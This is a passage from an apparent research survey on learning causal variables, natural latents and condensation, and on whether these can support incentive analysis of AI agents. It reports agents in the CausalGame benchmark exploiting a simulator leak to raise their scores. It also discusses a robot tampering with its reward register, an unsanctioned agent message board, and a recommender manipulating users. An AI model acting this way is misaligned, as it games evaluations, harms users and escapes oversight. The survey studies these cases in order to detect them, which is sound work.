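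Two papers from 2026 reuse the light tunnel for easier tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a light sensor's reading from the lamp's colour settings. *CDFM* (2026) infers the arrows between variables that the tunnel already measures, and does well after training only on synthetic data. Neither tries to recover the inputs from images, so they don't change the 2025 result.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests its method on two variables that influence each other, although the method considers only structures without such feedback. When both directions mattered equally, the method gave each of the two opposite structures a weight of about 0.42. Its prediction accuracy was still 12.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. Averaging over opposite structures may be sensible for prediction, but it doesn't settle a conclusion about incentives, which may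 depend on the direction of influence.

Interactive tests let the learner choose its own experiments. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 language-model agents on designing drones that must survive bad weather and enemy attacks. An agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and it sees damage reports only for the survivors. In one scenario, a working antenna makes a drone easier to detect, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes its drones less likely to survive.

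The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68% survival, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably no longer reflect what language models can do.

In a side result that matters more here, some agents probed the simulator's software and found an identifier that revealed the hidden scenario. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points on the affected trials, until the researchers fixed the leak. The game had a fully specified causal model, with variables for weather, detection and damage to each part, but a diagram containing all of them would have had no node for the identifier.

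### Incentive analysis with learned variables

No published study appears to have used learned causal variables as the nodes of an incentive analysis. Hahm and colleagues come closest, with a language model that draws its own influence diagram. But the agent only receives the diagram as text in its prompt, and no step applies the path criterion.

The light tunnel could support a proper test. In the CITRIS experiment, the second filter turns according to a rule that Gamella and colleagues designed to make the images as blue as possible relative to red. For example, a test could treat this filter's angle as a decision and the ratio of blue to red as the utility. The filter can't affect the lamp or the other filter, so a correct analysis would find no instrumental control incentive on any of the other four inputs.

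If the learned variable for red light also contains part of the second filter's angle, a path runs from the decision through "red" to the utility, and the analysis wrongly finds a possible incentive. CITRIS mixed the inputs badly enough to make such errors likely. Researchers could count these errors, which would be more useful to an incentive analyst than another correlation score.

### A fixed set of variables

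Most methods assume that the same hidden variables are present throughout. Gamella and colleagues set the contrastive method to look for five variables, the correct number. Jiang and Aragam prove that a graph can be recovered without knowing the number of hidden variables in advance, but their theorem still requires that number to stay the same.

Researchers can also set a method to learn more variables than they expect to need. Chen and colleagues allow for this in *CausalVerse* by scoring only the learned variables that best match the true ones. An analyst who doesn't have the true variables can't tell which learned ones to keep.

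In an open-ended environment, the number of variables is unknown and can grow. For example, an algorithm might read two variables from the logs of a group of AI agents: how busy they are and how well their work is going. If the agents then start a message board, the algorithm still returns two numbers, and the board's traffic probably makes the agents look busier. The analyst can't tell from the output that the diagram is missing a node.

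*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) allows the relationships between hidden variables to change gradually, as when a car moves from a straight road into a bend. This is more realistic than a sudden switch between fixed sets of relationships. But the variables and the function that recovers them from the data stay the same.

### An invertible and unchanging mixing function

The tunnel tests showed that noise alone may be enough to make a method that assumes noiseless mixing fail. Lost information is another problem. If two agents can talk through a channel that the logs don't cover, different hidden states produce identical logs, so the mixing function has no inverse.

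Newer theory partly relaxes the need for an inverse by using earlier measurements to fill in what the current one leaves out. CaRiNG, a method of this kind, was one of the better of the five methods in the *CausalVerse* video tests, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.22. Earlier measurements can't help with something that never leaves a trace in the logs.

The mixing function must also be the same in every environment, or it no longer cancels when von Kügelgen and colleagues divide one environment's density by another's. Take a Gaussian hidden variable with the same variance in two environments, but a mean of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Suppose the logs record it directly in the first environment, $x = z$, but a software update makes the second environment record $x = z + 1$. The recorded values then have mean 1 in both environments, and

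$$\frac{p'(x)}{p''(x)} = 1$$

for every $x$. The experiment really did change the variable, but the data contain no sign of it.

A capable agent might cause such a change itself. If a recommender can alter how the platform records a user's mood, it can raise the learned variable without affecting the user, or affect the user without changing the learned variable. The analyst could add a node for the recording process, but would have to think of it first. The results of Lee and colleagues, Ng and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all rely on the mixing function staying fixed.

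### Enough varied interventions

*CausalVerse* tested a method that needs at least $2n + 1$ environments to recover $n$ changing variables, but the method had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new scene with enough environments, the method's estimates correlated clearly better with the true variables. Wrong environment labels harmed the results more than having too few environments did. With wrong labels, one $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

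Lee and colleagues need far fewer environments because they change many variables at once. Their main practical example is gene editing, where biologists can alter several genes in the same cell. But for every pair of variables, the experiments must still target each one without the other, which is impossible if a variable appears only after the experiments end.

*TRACE* reduces the need for data in another way. Its training data come from a few basic mechanisms, and every later mechanism is a weighted average of those. If $W^{(k)}$ is the matrix of causal strengths for basic mechanism $k$, the strengths at time $t$ are

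$$W(t) = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, W^{(k)},$$

where the weights $\alpha_k(t)$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Fan and colleagues recovered the weights with a correlation of up to 0.99, including for blends that never appeared in training.

This works well for a system that moves between familiar states. But if one variable has no effect on another in any of the basic mechanisms, the corresponding entry is 0 in every matrix, and so in every average of them. Suppose a user's mood has never affected purchases on a platform, and the platform then opens a shop where agitated users spend more. No blend of the old mechanisms would include an arrow from mood to purchases. A recommender rewarded for purchases would have a new incentive to agitate users, but the learned diagram would not show it.

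### Independent mechanisms

Under the independent mechanisms assumption, changing one variable's mechanism (the function that sets its value) does not change the other variables' mechanisms, and knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues give the standard example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way everywhere.

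Agents break this assumption. In the earlier recommender example, the best policy is to show political posts because they agitate users. If political posts stopped agitating users, the recommender would switch to apolitical ones. A change in one mechanism, how users react, would therefore change another, the recommender's policy.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a mechanism violates the assumption if it is an agent's decision rule, or if it is strategically relevant to one, meaning that changing it could change which decision rule is best. They use a test from game theory to find the relevant mechanisms in a graph. The test adds a hypothetical new cause to a variable. The variable's mechanism is relevant if the new cause could still carry information about the agent's utility after we know the agent's decision and everything it observed when deciding.

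Every variable on a path from the decision to the utility passes this test, because a new cause of that variable could affect the utility through the rest of the path. These variables also meet the path criterion for a possible instrumental control incentive. So wherever the graph allows such an incentive, it also allows the variable's mechanism to be strategically relevant. Assuming independent mechanisms can therefore be a bad choice for the variables an incentive analyst cares about, even if it is a good one for variables such as the weather.

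This causes trouble mainly when an algorithm learns the variables. The incentive formula already expects the agent to choose its best policy, so it can accommodate a decision rule that responds to the other mechanisms. An algorithm that compares environments may not. Suppose an experimenter sets opinions in two environments, making users mostly agitated in one and mostly calm in the other. Writing $o$ for opinion, $d$ for the choice of post and $\pi$ for the policy, the ratio of densities is

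$$\frac{p'(x)}{p''(x)} = \frac{p'(o)}{p''(o)} \times \frac{\pi'(d)}{\pi''(d)}.$$

If the recommender keeps the same policy, the last fraction equals 1 and the ratio depends only on opinion. If the recommender adapts, the ratio also depends on the posts, and an algorithm that attributes the ratio to a single variable will mix opinion with the posts.

One remedy is to stop the agent from adapting during data collection. Kenton and colleagues point out that most agents trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if retrained. An engineer could therefore freeze a recommender, run the experiments, learn the variables, and use them to analyse what training would favour. This is probably the most practical approach for a single system that the engineer controls. But a frozen recommender shows only the posts its current policy selects, and retraining may lead it to posts whose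 effects are absent from the data. An agent that learns while in use, or can read about a change and respond, is also harder to freeze.

Users keep adapting even when the recommender is frozen, and people are also agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A user who discovers that one click on an angry post brings a week of them may stop clicking. The mechanism for clicks then responds to the recommender's policy. This affects the incentive analysis because Kenton and colleagues trust the graphical method only when decision rules are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

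Theories that allow several mechanisms to change at once can treat an adapting policy as one more change, but they still require the changes to be varied enough. If the recommender adapts every time users' reactions change, no environment changes the reactions without also changing the policy, so the separation that Lee and colleagues require is missing. Ng and colleagues allow much more general changes, but they also need enough variation between environments, and a policy that always follows users' reactions reduces that variation.

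An analyst could instead treat the mechanisms as variables, as Kenton and colleagues do. They suggest that their method for finding agents could first identify the mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms, so that researchers would assume independence only where it holds. That method needs a list of variables to begin with, so the step that learns them has to come first. It also takes a lot of computation or time. Each change to a mechanism has to last long enough for the agent to adapt, and measuring the agent's policy then takes many rounds of interaction. In a simulation, this means retraining the agent for every data point. With real users, it could mean waiting months for their habits to settle, by which time the platform may have changed too.

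## Natural abstractions and natural latents

Work on natural abstractions starts from the observers of the data rather than the process that generated it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that very different minds would learn the same summaries of the world. If he is right, an analyst would have a reason beyond personal taste to choose those summaries as variables, and could expect an AI system to use them too.

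### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: most physical systems have a summary that keeps the information relevant "far away" and has far fewer dimensions than the system.
- Human-compatibility: people use these summaries as the concepts of ordinary thought and language.
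- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth gives predicting a sled's speed as one example. The sled and the hill contain an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as the slope and the friction, are enough for a good prediction. Wentworth regards finding such quantities as, in a sense, the central project of science.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. The world could have good summaries while minds with different senses or goals learned different ones. AI systems could agree on summaries that no human uses, which would not help a human analyst much. Wentworth calls abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims, and he calls convergence a mathematical claim.

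*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's research, separates the hypothesis from a particular mathematical description of abstractions as redundant information. The description could be wrong even if many minds do share the same concepts. AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents natural abstractions as part of his broader plan to understand agency, with examples ranging from bacteria looking for sugar to financial markets.

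### Information at a distance

In the slides for the talk *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Most details aren't relevant far away. For example, knowing the position of one molecule in a sealed, insulated gas barely helps predict the state of the gas a minute later, but its total energy stays the same.

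The Telephone theorem, for which Chan, Lang and Jenner supply a formal proof, describes what information survives as it passes along a chain of states, each of which depends only on the one before. The amount of information that the latest state carries about the first can't rise, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. In the limit, each step passes on all the information that remains, so some function of one state always equals some function of the next.

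In an invented example, a clerk copies a record with two yes-or-no entries by hand, then copies the copy, and so on. Each time, the clerk copies the first entry correctly but has a one in ten chance of getting the second wrong. After five copies, the second entry matches the original 66% of the time. After twenty, it matches 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, so only the first entry is still relevant far from the original.

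The theorem doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. If the record had a million entries and the clerk copied them all perfectly, all of them would survive. Wentworth concedes the general point in *Brief responses to the critiques*, a reply to the review. Wentworth had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that exact constraints of this kind are low-dimensional in practice, an assumption the reply calls "arguably not true in general at all". Abstractability therefore still depends on what the world is like. The reviewers also doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether different minds converge, and pointed to how little it had settled after almost two years.

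### Two observers with different hidden variables

The current theory replaces distance with a question about translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same data. They agree on how to divide the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and on the probability of every combination of values, but may disagree about anything else. Alice explains the data with a hidden variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a hidden variable $\Lambda^B$. These could be completely different, since models with the same predictions can have different contents, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Alice wants to know when she can be sure of translating Bob's variable into hers.

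The answer uses two properties. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls. Early rolls help us predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so they stop helping once we know it. Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's and Bob's hidden variables to mediate between the parts of the data, because they think a good model should explain why those parts are related.

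A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part determines it alone, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch reveals the colour. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gives an exact example, shown here with numbers added. Two codes have eight binary digits each. The first four digits are the same in both codes, and the rest are independent coin tosses. The four shared digits are a natural latent. They are redundant because we can read them from either code, and they mediate because once we know them, the rest of one code doesn't help us predict the rest of the other. The entire first code also mediates, but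 it isn't redundant, because we can't work out its last four digits from the second code. The first digit alone is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the codes still share three other digits.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, anything the two parts share has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable is something they share.

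The exact version has a short proof for discrete variables. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates, $\Lambda'$ is redundant, and $\Lambda$ is fixed at one value. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$. Let $p$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ has some particular value. The probability that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both have that value is $p$, because they are equal, and also $p^2$, because they are independent, so $p$ must be 0 or 1. Therefore, once we know $\Lambda$, only one value of $\Lambda'$ is possible.

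Real data rarely satisfy either condition perfectly, so the theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the amount of information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once we know $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be a limit on the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know either part. If $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$, then

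$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines all the others.

### When a translation is guaranteed

By the translation theorem, Alice can be sure her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

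The "if" half follows at once from the first theorem. Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines hers.

For the "only if" half, suppose Alice has such a guarantee. It must cover every mediator that Bob could use. Bob could use $X_1$, because once we know $X_1$, it is constant and therefore independent of $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ too. Her variable is therefore redundant, and it already mediates, so it is a natural latent.

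With the two codes, Alice would use the four shared digits. If Bob used the entire first code, he could recover her variable by dropping the last four digits. If Alice instead used the first code and Bob the second, neither could work out the other's variable.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Alice can't recover the extra digits that Bob kept. If both observers have natural latents, each variable determines the other, so they contain the same information, though perhaps in a different form. For instance, Bob could scramble the four shared digits into a single number from 0 to 15. In causal representation learning, this is called block recovery.

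The theorem also relies on Alice and Bob agreeing on how to divide the data. Suppose they put the odd-numbered digits of both codes in one part and the even-numbered digits in the other. The two parts are then independent, because both copies of each shared digit fall in the same part. The only natural latent is a constant, which contains no information about the codes.

Translation is a weaker result than convergence. When Bob uses the entire first code, his hidden variable contains the shared digits, but he doesn't treat them as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect real systems to separate out shared information. A system that can pass on only limited information should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that has to work even when it loses some of its inputs should favour information it can get from any of them. Both expectations are reasonable,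 but the theorem doesn't prove them, and it doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that two people who want to communicate would still have to work out which of the other's words refer to which natural latents.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with a coin. Carol thinks the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

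The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within roughly 0.03, and biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the possibilities. In those cases the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first median, and almost none otherwise, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. Summing over all possible pairs of head counts gives 0.058 bits.

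In the theorem's formula, the mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Someone who knew the bias would therefore have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit for someone who knew nothing. The true limit is half that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and contributes no error.

Neither the median nor the exact bias is a natural latent here. The median doesn't mediate between the batches. Flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will almost certainly have the same median as flips of one that lands heads 95% of the time, so even given the median, the number of heads in the first batch helps us predict the second. The exact bias does mediate, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. A rounded bias is a compromise, since coarser rounding makes it easier to determine from each batch but leaves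 more dependence between the batches.

The size of the parts matters too. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant when each of 1,000 rolls is a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, because each half gives a good estimate of the bias.

### Temperature, and when natural latents exist

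Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, anyone can measure the temperature quite precisely from any small chunk that still contains a great many molecules, so temperature is approximately redundant across chunks. It also approximately mediates between them. Because the molecules move chaotically, the details of one chunk give no information, given the temperature, about the details of another that isn't too close. Wentworth and Lorell expect that in any process that conserves one part of its state for a long time and scrambles the rest, the conserved part is similarly an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. This recovers the earlier idea of information that survives at a distance.

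Two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ have an exact natural latent if and only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$ and the parts are independent given that shared value. In the two codes, the shared value is the first four digits.

In the exact case, an analyst can check for a natural latent by listing every value of $X_1$ and every value of $X_2$, then drawing a line between each value of $X_1$ and each value of $X_2$ that can occur with it. Each redundant variable must be constant across values connected by a chain of lines. The label that says which connected group the values are in is therefore the largest redundant variable, and it is a natural latent if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent within every group.

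Many distributions fail this check. Suppose two sensors each report 0 and 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the lines connect everything into one group. The only redundant variable is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors agree. The same is true of any two dependent variables whose values can occur in every combination, including correlated Gaussians.

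Approximation helps only a little with the sensors. Harwood and Gillen consider two simple candidates that exist for any distribution. A constant is perfectly redundant, but its mediation error is all the information the sensors share, about 0.53 bits. A copy of one sensor mediates perfectly, but knowing the other sensor's report still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the copy. Both errors are large, since each sensor reports only one bit. No other function of the two reports has a smaller total error than the copy.

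There may still be a real hidden state behind the sensors. If each sensor independently misreported that state about 5% of the time, the two would agree about 90% of the time. The state would mediate between them, but neither sensor would determine it. With 1,000 such sensors split in half, a majority vote in either half would almost always recover the state, so the state would be very close to a natural latent.

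### A looser definition, and a repaired proof

Wentworth and Lorell's definition requires each part to determine the latent, so they call such latents deterministic. Their earlier work used a looser kind, which they call stochastic. A stochastic natural latent also mediates, but neither part has to determine it. It is enough that once we know one part, the other adds little information about the latent:

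$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that two variables share once we know a third. The exact bias of Carol's coin does much better by this standard. One batch of flips never determines the bias, but by a rough calculation, a second batch reduces the uncertainty about it by only half a bit.

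In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say that the stochastic definition gave much less satisfying guarantees, with an "ugly and confusing caveat" attached to everything. They preferred the deterministic definition but didn't want results that applied to fewer cases, so they hoped to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a similar error.

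*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it and found a fatal flaw, a step that could increase the error without limit. They still believed the claim. In numerical searches over small distributions, the total error of the best deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

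A year after the first attempt, Lorell used language models to help prove the result in Lean, a proof-checking language. For any two parts with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others, also working with AI, soon reduced the constant to 96 and proved a version for more than two parts. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, so the worst case is slightly worse than the numerical searches suggested.

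The constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which may be too large to be useful. A constant of 2 would guarantee an error of at most 0.02 bits.

The theorem also limits only the total error, and a stronger version that limited each error separately would be false. In the two-sensor example, suppose a stochastic latent copies the first sensor at random one time in a hundred and otherwise stays blank. This reduces the mediation error by 1% and adds about 0.005 bits of redundancy error. A deterministic latent that mediated at least as well couldn't be constant, so its redundancy error would be at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much.

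### Condensation

Natural latents describe what all the parts of the data have in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also covers concepts that only some parts share. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of their questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

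If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need an explanation of differential equations, it is best to put that explanation in a third notebook with both tags, so that a visitor who asks about both subjects gets it only once. Ordinary data compression provides no such reason to separate out shared ideas.

In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are hidden variables, and information in bits replaces the amount of text. Eisenstat counts only the information a notebook adds to the more widely tagged notebooks that the clerk fetches with it. The total for a set of questions is always at least the information in their answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

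For example, either of the two eight-digit codes takes at least 8 bits on its own, and both together take at least 12. Only the last arrangement achieves these minimums in every case.

| Notebooks | Cost of first code | Cost of second code | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A separate notebook for each code | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| First code in a shared notebook, the rest of the second in its own | 8 | 12 | 12 |
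| Shared digits in one notebook, the rest of each code in its own | 8 | 8 | 12 |

In the third arrangement, the shared notebook contains the entire first code, which is the strange mediator that Bob could use in the translation theorem. Condensation penalises this choice because a visitor who asks only about the second code has to read four irrelevant digits.

Condensation can also succeed where no natural latent exists. Suppose someone tosses three coins, A, B and C, and records the results in three lists. The first list records A and B, the second A and C, and the third B and C. No coin appears on all three lists, so the only variable that every list determines is a constant, which can't explain the overlaps. But a notebook for each coin, tagged with the two lists that include it, is a perfect condensation.

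Eisenstat proved that two approximately perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. Each latent variable in a condensation helps describe a particular set of the observed variables. If both condensations are perfect, a latent variable in one, together with all those whose sets contain its own, determines the corresponding group in the other. A natural latent is the special case where one latent variable helps describe every observed variable and each of the others helps describe only one.

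According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat wants to explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation also picks out a correct set of hidden variables, up to relabelling, whenever its conditions hold.

Those conditions sometimes don't hold even approximately. Let two bits be independent coin tosses, and let a third record whether they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no two share any information. Storing each bit separately takes three bits, although any two determine the third. Everyday concepts can have the same problem. No single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, though the atoms together do. A natural latent for "dog" would have to be defined over larger parts,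 such as tissue samples that contain DNA.

Demski also criticises condensation as a model of thinking because it ignores how much computation is needed and its results depend on visitors asking several questions at once. If everyone asked just one, the desk could compress each answer separately and would not need shared concepts.

Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a further difficulty for the version that stores strings of digits. In a random string where 70% of the digits are 1s, each digit contains about 0.88 bits of information, but a notebook can't hold less than one bit. If each digit has its own notebook, recording the 70% figure saves no space. Bundling digits together is an alternative, but it is wasteful for anyone who asks about only one digit. Gillen thinks Eisenstat may have a solution in which the most widely tagged notebook supplies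 probabilities for the contents of the others.

### Concepts that need many observations

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the theory's requirement that a single observation reveal a hidden variable. An "almost perfect" condensation requires only that enough of the relevant observations reveal it together. Such a condensation also limits the number of hidden variables and requires them to account for nearly all the dependence between observations.

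Eisenstat's example is a bag of loaded dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum gives little information about either die's bias. But if each die contributes to many sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of sums, the biases are an almost perfect condensation of the data.

How closely two observers' variables match then depends on how much their concepts overlap. If each hidden variable affects a clearly different set of observations, the variables in two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of variables in one condensation determines each variable in the other. Eisenstat says that theorems like these can be proved, but that the definition still contains somewhat arbitrary choices and needs examples less artificial than the dice.

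Concepts at similar scales are particularly hard to separate. In a picture of a tree, one hidden variable might describe the tree's overall position and shape, and another might describe a branch. An observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at a tiny branch, so the two variables stay separate. But if the branch makes up much of the tree, information about one gets mixed with information about the other.

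A random walk raises the same problem in a simpler form. A walker takes one step left or right each second, and an observer wants to summarise the path. The observer could record the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Each recorded position mediates exactly between what came before and what came after. But a second observer could divide the time at other moments and do equally well. Eisenstat expects that a few of one observer's positions would be enough to estimate each of the other's. The two observers could then translate between their models without sharing any hidden variable.

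## Would natural latents give the right variables for incentive analysis?

Wentworth and Lorell designed natural latents so that one observer could translate another's concepts. To use a variable in an incentive diagram, the analyst also has to know how the agent's decision would change it and how changing it would affect utility, including under decisions the agent never makes.

### Same probabilities, different incentives

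Whether a variable is a natural latent depends only on probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell draw their conditions as graphs with arrows, but the arrows only describe how a joint distribution can be split into factors. A distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every such graph, so the arrows don't show what an action would change.

In an invented example, two log files each contain one bit. The bits always match, and each is 1 half the time, so the shared bit is a natural latent. There are at least three possible reasons for the match:

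- A hidden event sets both bits.
- A program copies the bit from file 1 into file 2.
- A program copies the bit from file 2 into file 1.

Suppose an agent can overwrite file 1 before any copying happens, and its utility is the bit that ends up in file 2. If the program copies file 1 into file 2, writing a 1 raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the bit in file 1. In the other two cases, overwriting file 1 doesn't affect utility, so the agent has no such incentive. The natural latent is the same in all three cases.

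Setting the shared bit is also ambiguous. If a hidden event set both files and the agent then overwrites file 1, the files may differ, in which case the latent no longer has a single value. "Set the latent to 1" could mean changing file 1, file 2 or the hidden event, and these have different effects on utility, just as different ways of changing total cholesterol have different effects.

Natural latents do better when the two parts are the full state of a system now, $X_1$, and its state at some later time, $X_2$. Let $\Lambda = f(X_1)$ be a natural latent between them. Since $\Lambda$ mediates, the present state helps predict the later one only through $f$. If nothing outside $X_1$ affects both states, and an action changes only the present state, then

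$$P(X_2 \mid do(X_1 = x)) = P(X_2 \mid \Lambda = f(x)).$$

Any two actions that give the latent the same value therefore have the same later effects. For example, someone can heat a sealed gas with a flame or by stirring it, and once the gas settles, only its total energy affects its later behavior. Total cholesterol would not be a natural latent, because the heart's later state depends on LDL and HDL separately.

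This is the best answer to the objection, and it covers a useful class of variables. But the equation holds only for present states that occur in the data, so it may fail for a state that a new action creates. It also covers only later outcomes, so an agent that collects its reward before the gas settles could benefit from details that the temperature leaves out.

### Choosing the parts

The translation theorem assumes that the observers already agree on how to divide the data into parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though their proofs don't require this. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that every definition of natural abstractions proposed by 2023 needed such a division, and that an ordinary change of description can create or destroy the information the parts share.

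They give the example of two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so the two positions share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which may share no information. The invented numbers below are an exact example, in which the four rows are equally likely.

| Position of particle 1 | Position of particle 2 | Centre | Position 1 minus position 2 |
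|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

If the parts are the two positions, each determines the other, so the natural latent contains the complete state of the system. If the parts are the centre and the difference, neither helps predict the other, and the only natural latent is a constant. An agent rewarded for moving the pair to the positive side would have an incentive on the centre, but an analyst using the second division would have no node for that incentive.

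Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into parts. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of space and time. How an observer describes the inside of one patch doesn't matter, because recoding a patch leaves its information unchanged. One of the reviewers objected that describing many particles by their centre of mass seems perfectly reasonable. The reviewer also argued that a series of small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

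Wentworth's reply is persuasive for a gas or a gear. It helps less with the records of an AI system, which an analyst could divide by user, by machine or by hour. The reply also relies on the analyst knowing which things directly affect which others before looking for latents. This is the same kind of knowledge that a full incentive diagram requires, though much less of it.

### Variables recorded in one place

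A natural latent has to be recoverable from each part of the data, but something an agent can exploit may be stored in only one part. For example, the data on a cleaning robot might consist of camera footage of the room and the contents of the robot's memory. If the robot's reward is stored in a memory register, that register may appear only in the second part.

While the robot behaves as intended, the register is 1 exactly when the room is clean. The footage determines the register, so a single latent covers both. A diagram with this one node would show that the robot gains by making the room clean. If the robot sometimes writes to the register directly, the footage no longer determines the register, and no natural latent includes it. The register doesn't get its own node in either case, although the analyst most needs to know about the robot's incentive to change it.

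The software identifier that some agents found in the drone simulator may be a real case of this kind. The unsanctioned message board that METR described might be easier to find, since messages that many agents read are likely to leave traces in many agents' records.

Approximate natural latents can miss even a variable that both parts record, because their errors are measured in bits, regardless of how much the missing information affects the agent's reward. Suppose both parts record a flag that is on one time in a thousand, independently of everything else. A latent that ignores the flag has an extra mediation error of only about 0.011 bits. If turning the flag on gives the agent its maximum reward, this latent omits the variable that determines what the agent will do.

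The simplest fix is to add the reward register by hand. Engineers usually know where the reward is, and an incentive diagram needs a utility node anyway. Adding it doesn't help with intermediate variables, such as a permission setting that the agent must change to reach the register.

Condensation, the theory with the notebooks, offers another remedy because it also has a notebook for information that only one part contains. The register would be in the notebook for the robot's memory, but so would everything else that only the memory records. The analyst would therefore learn that some information in this notebook may matter, but not which information it is.

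A third possibility is to divide the data by time. If the reward affects how the robot behaves next week, next week's records contain some information about the register, so the register may count as redundant. This doesn't work for a variable that an agent uses once and then erases.

### A copied bit

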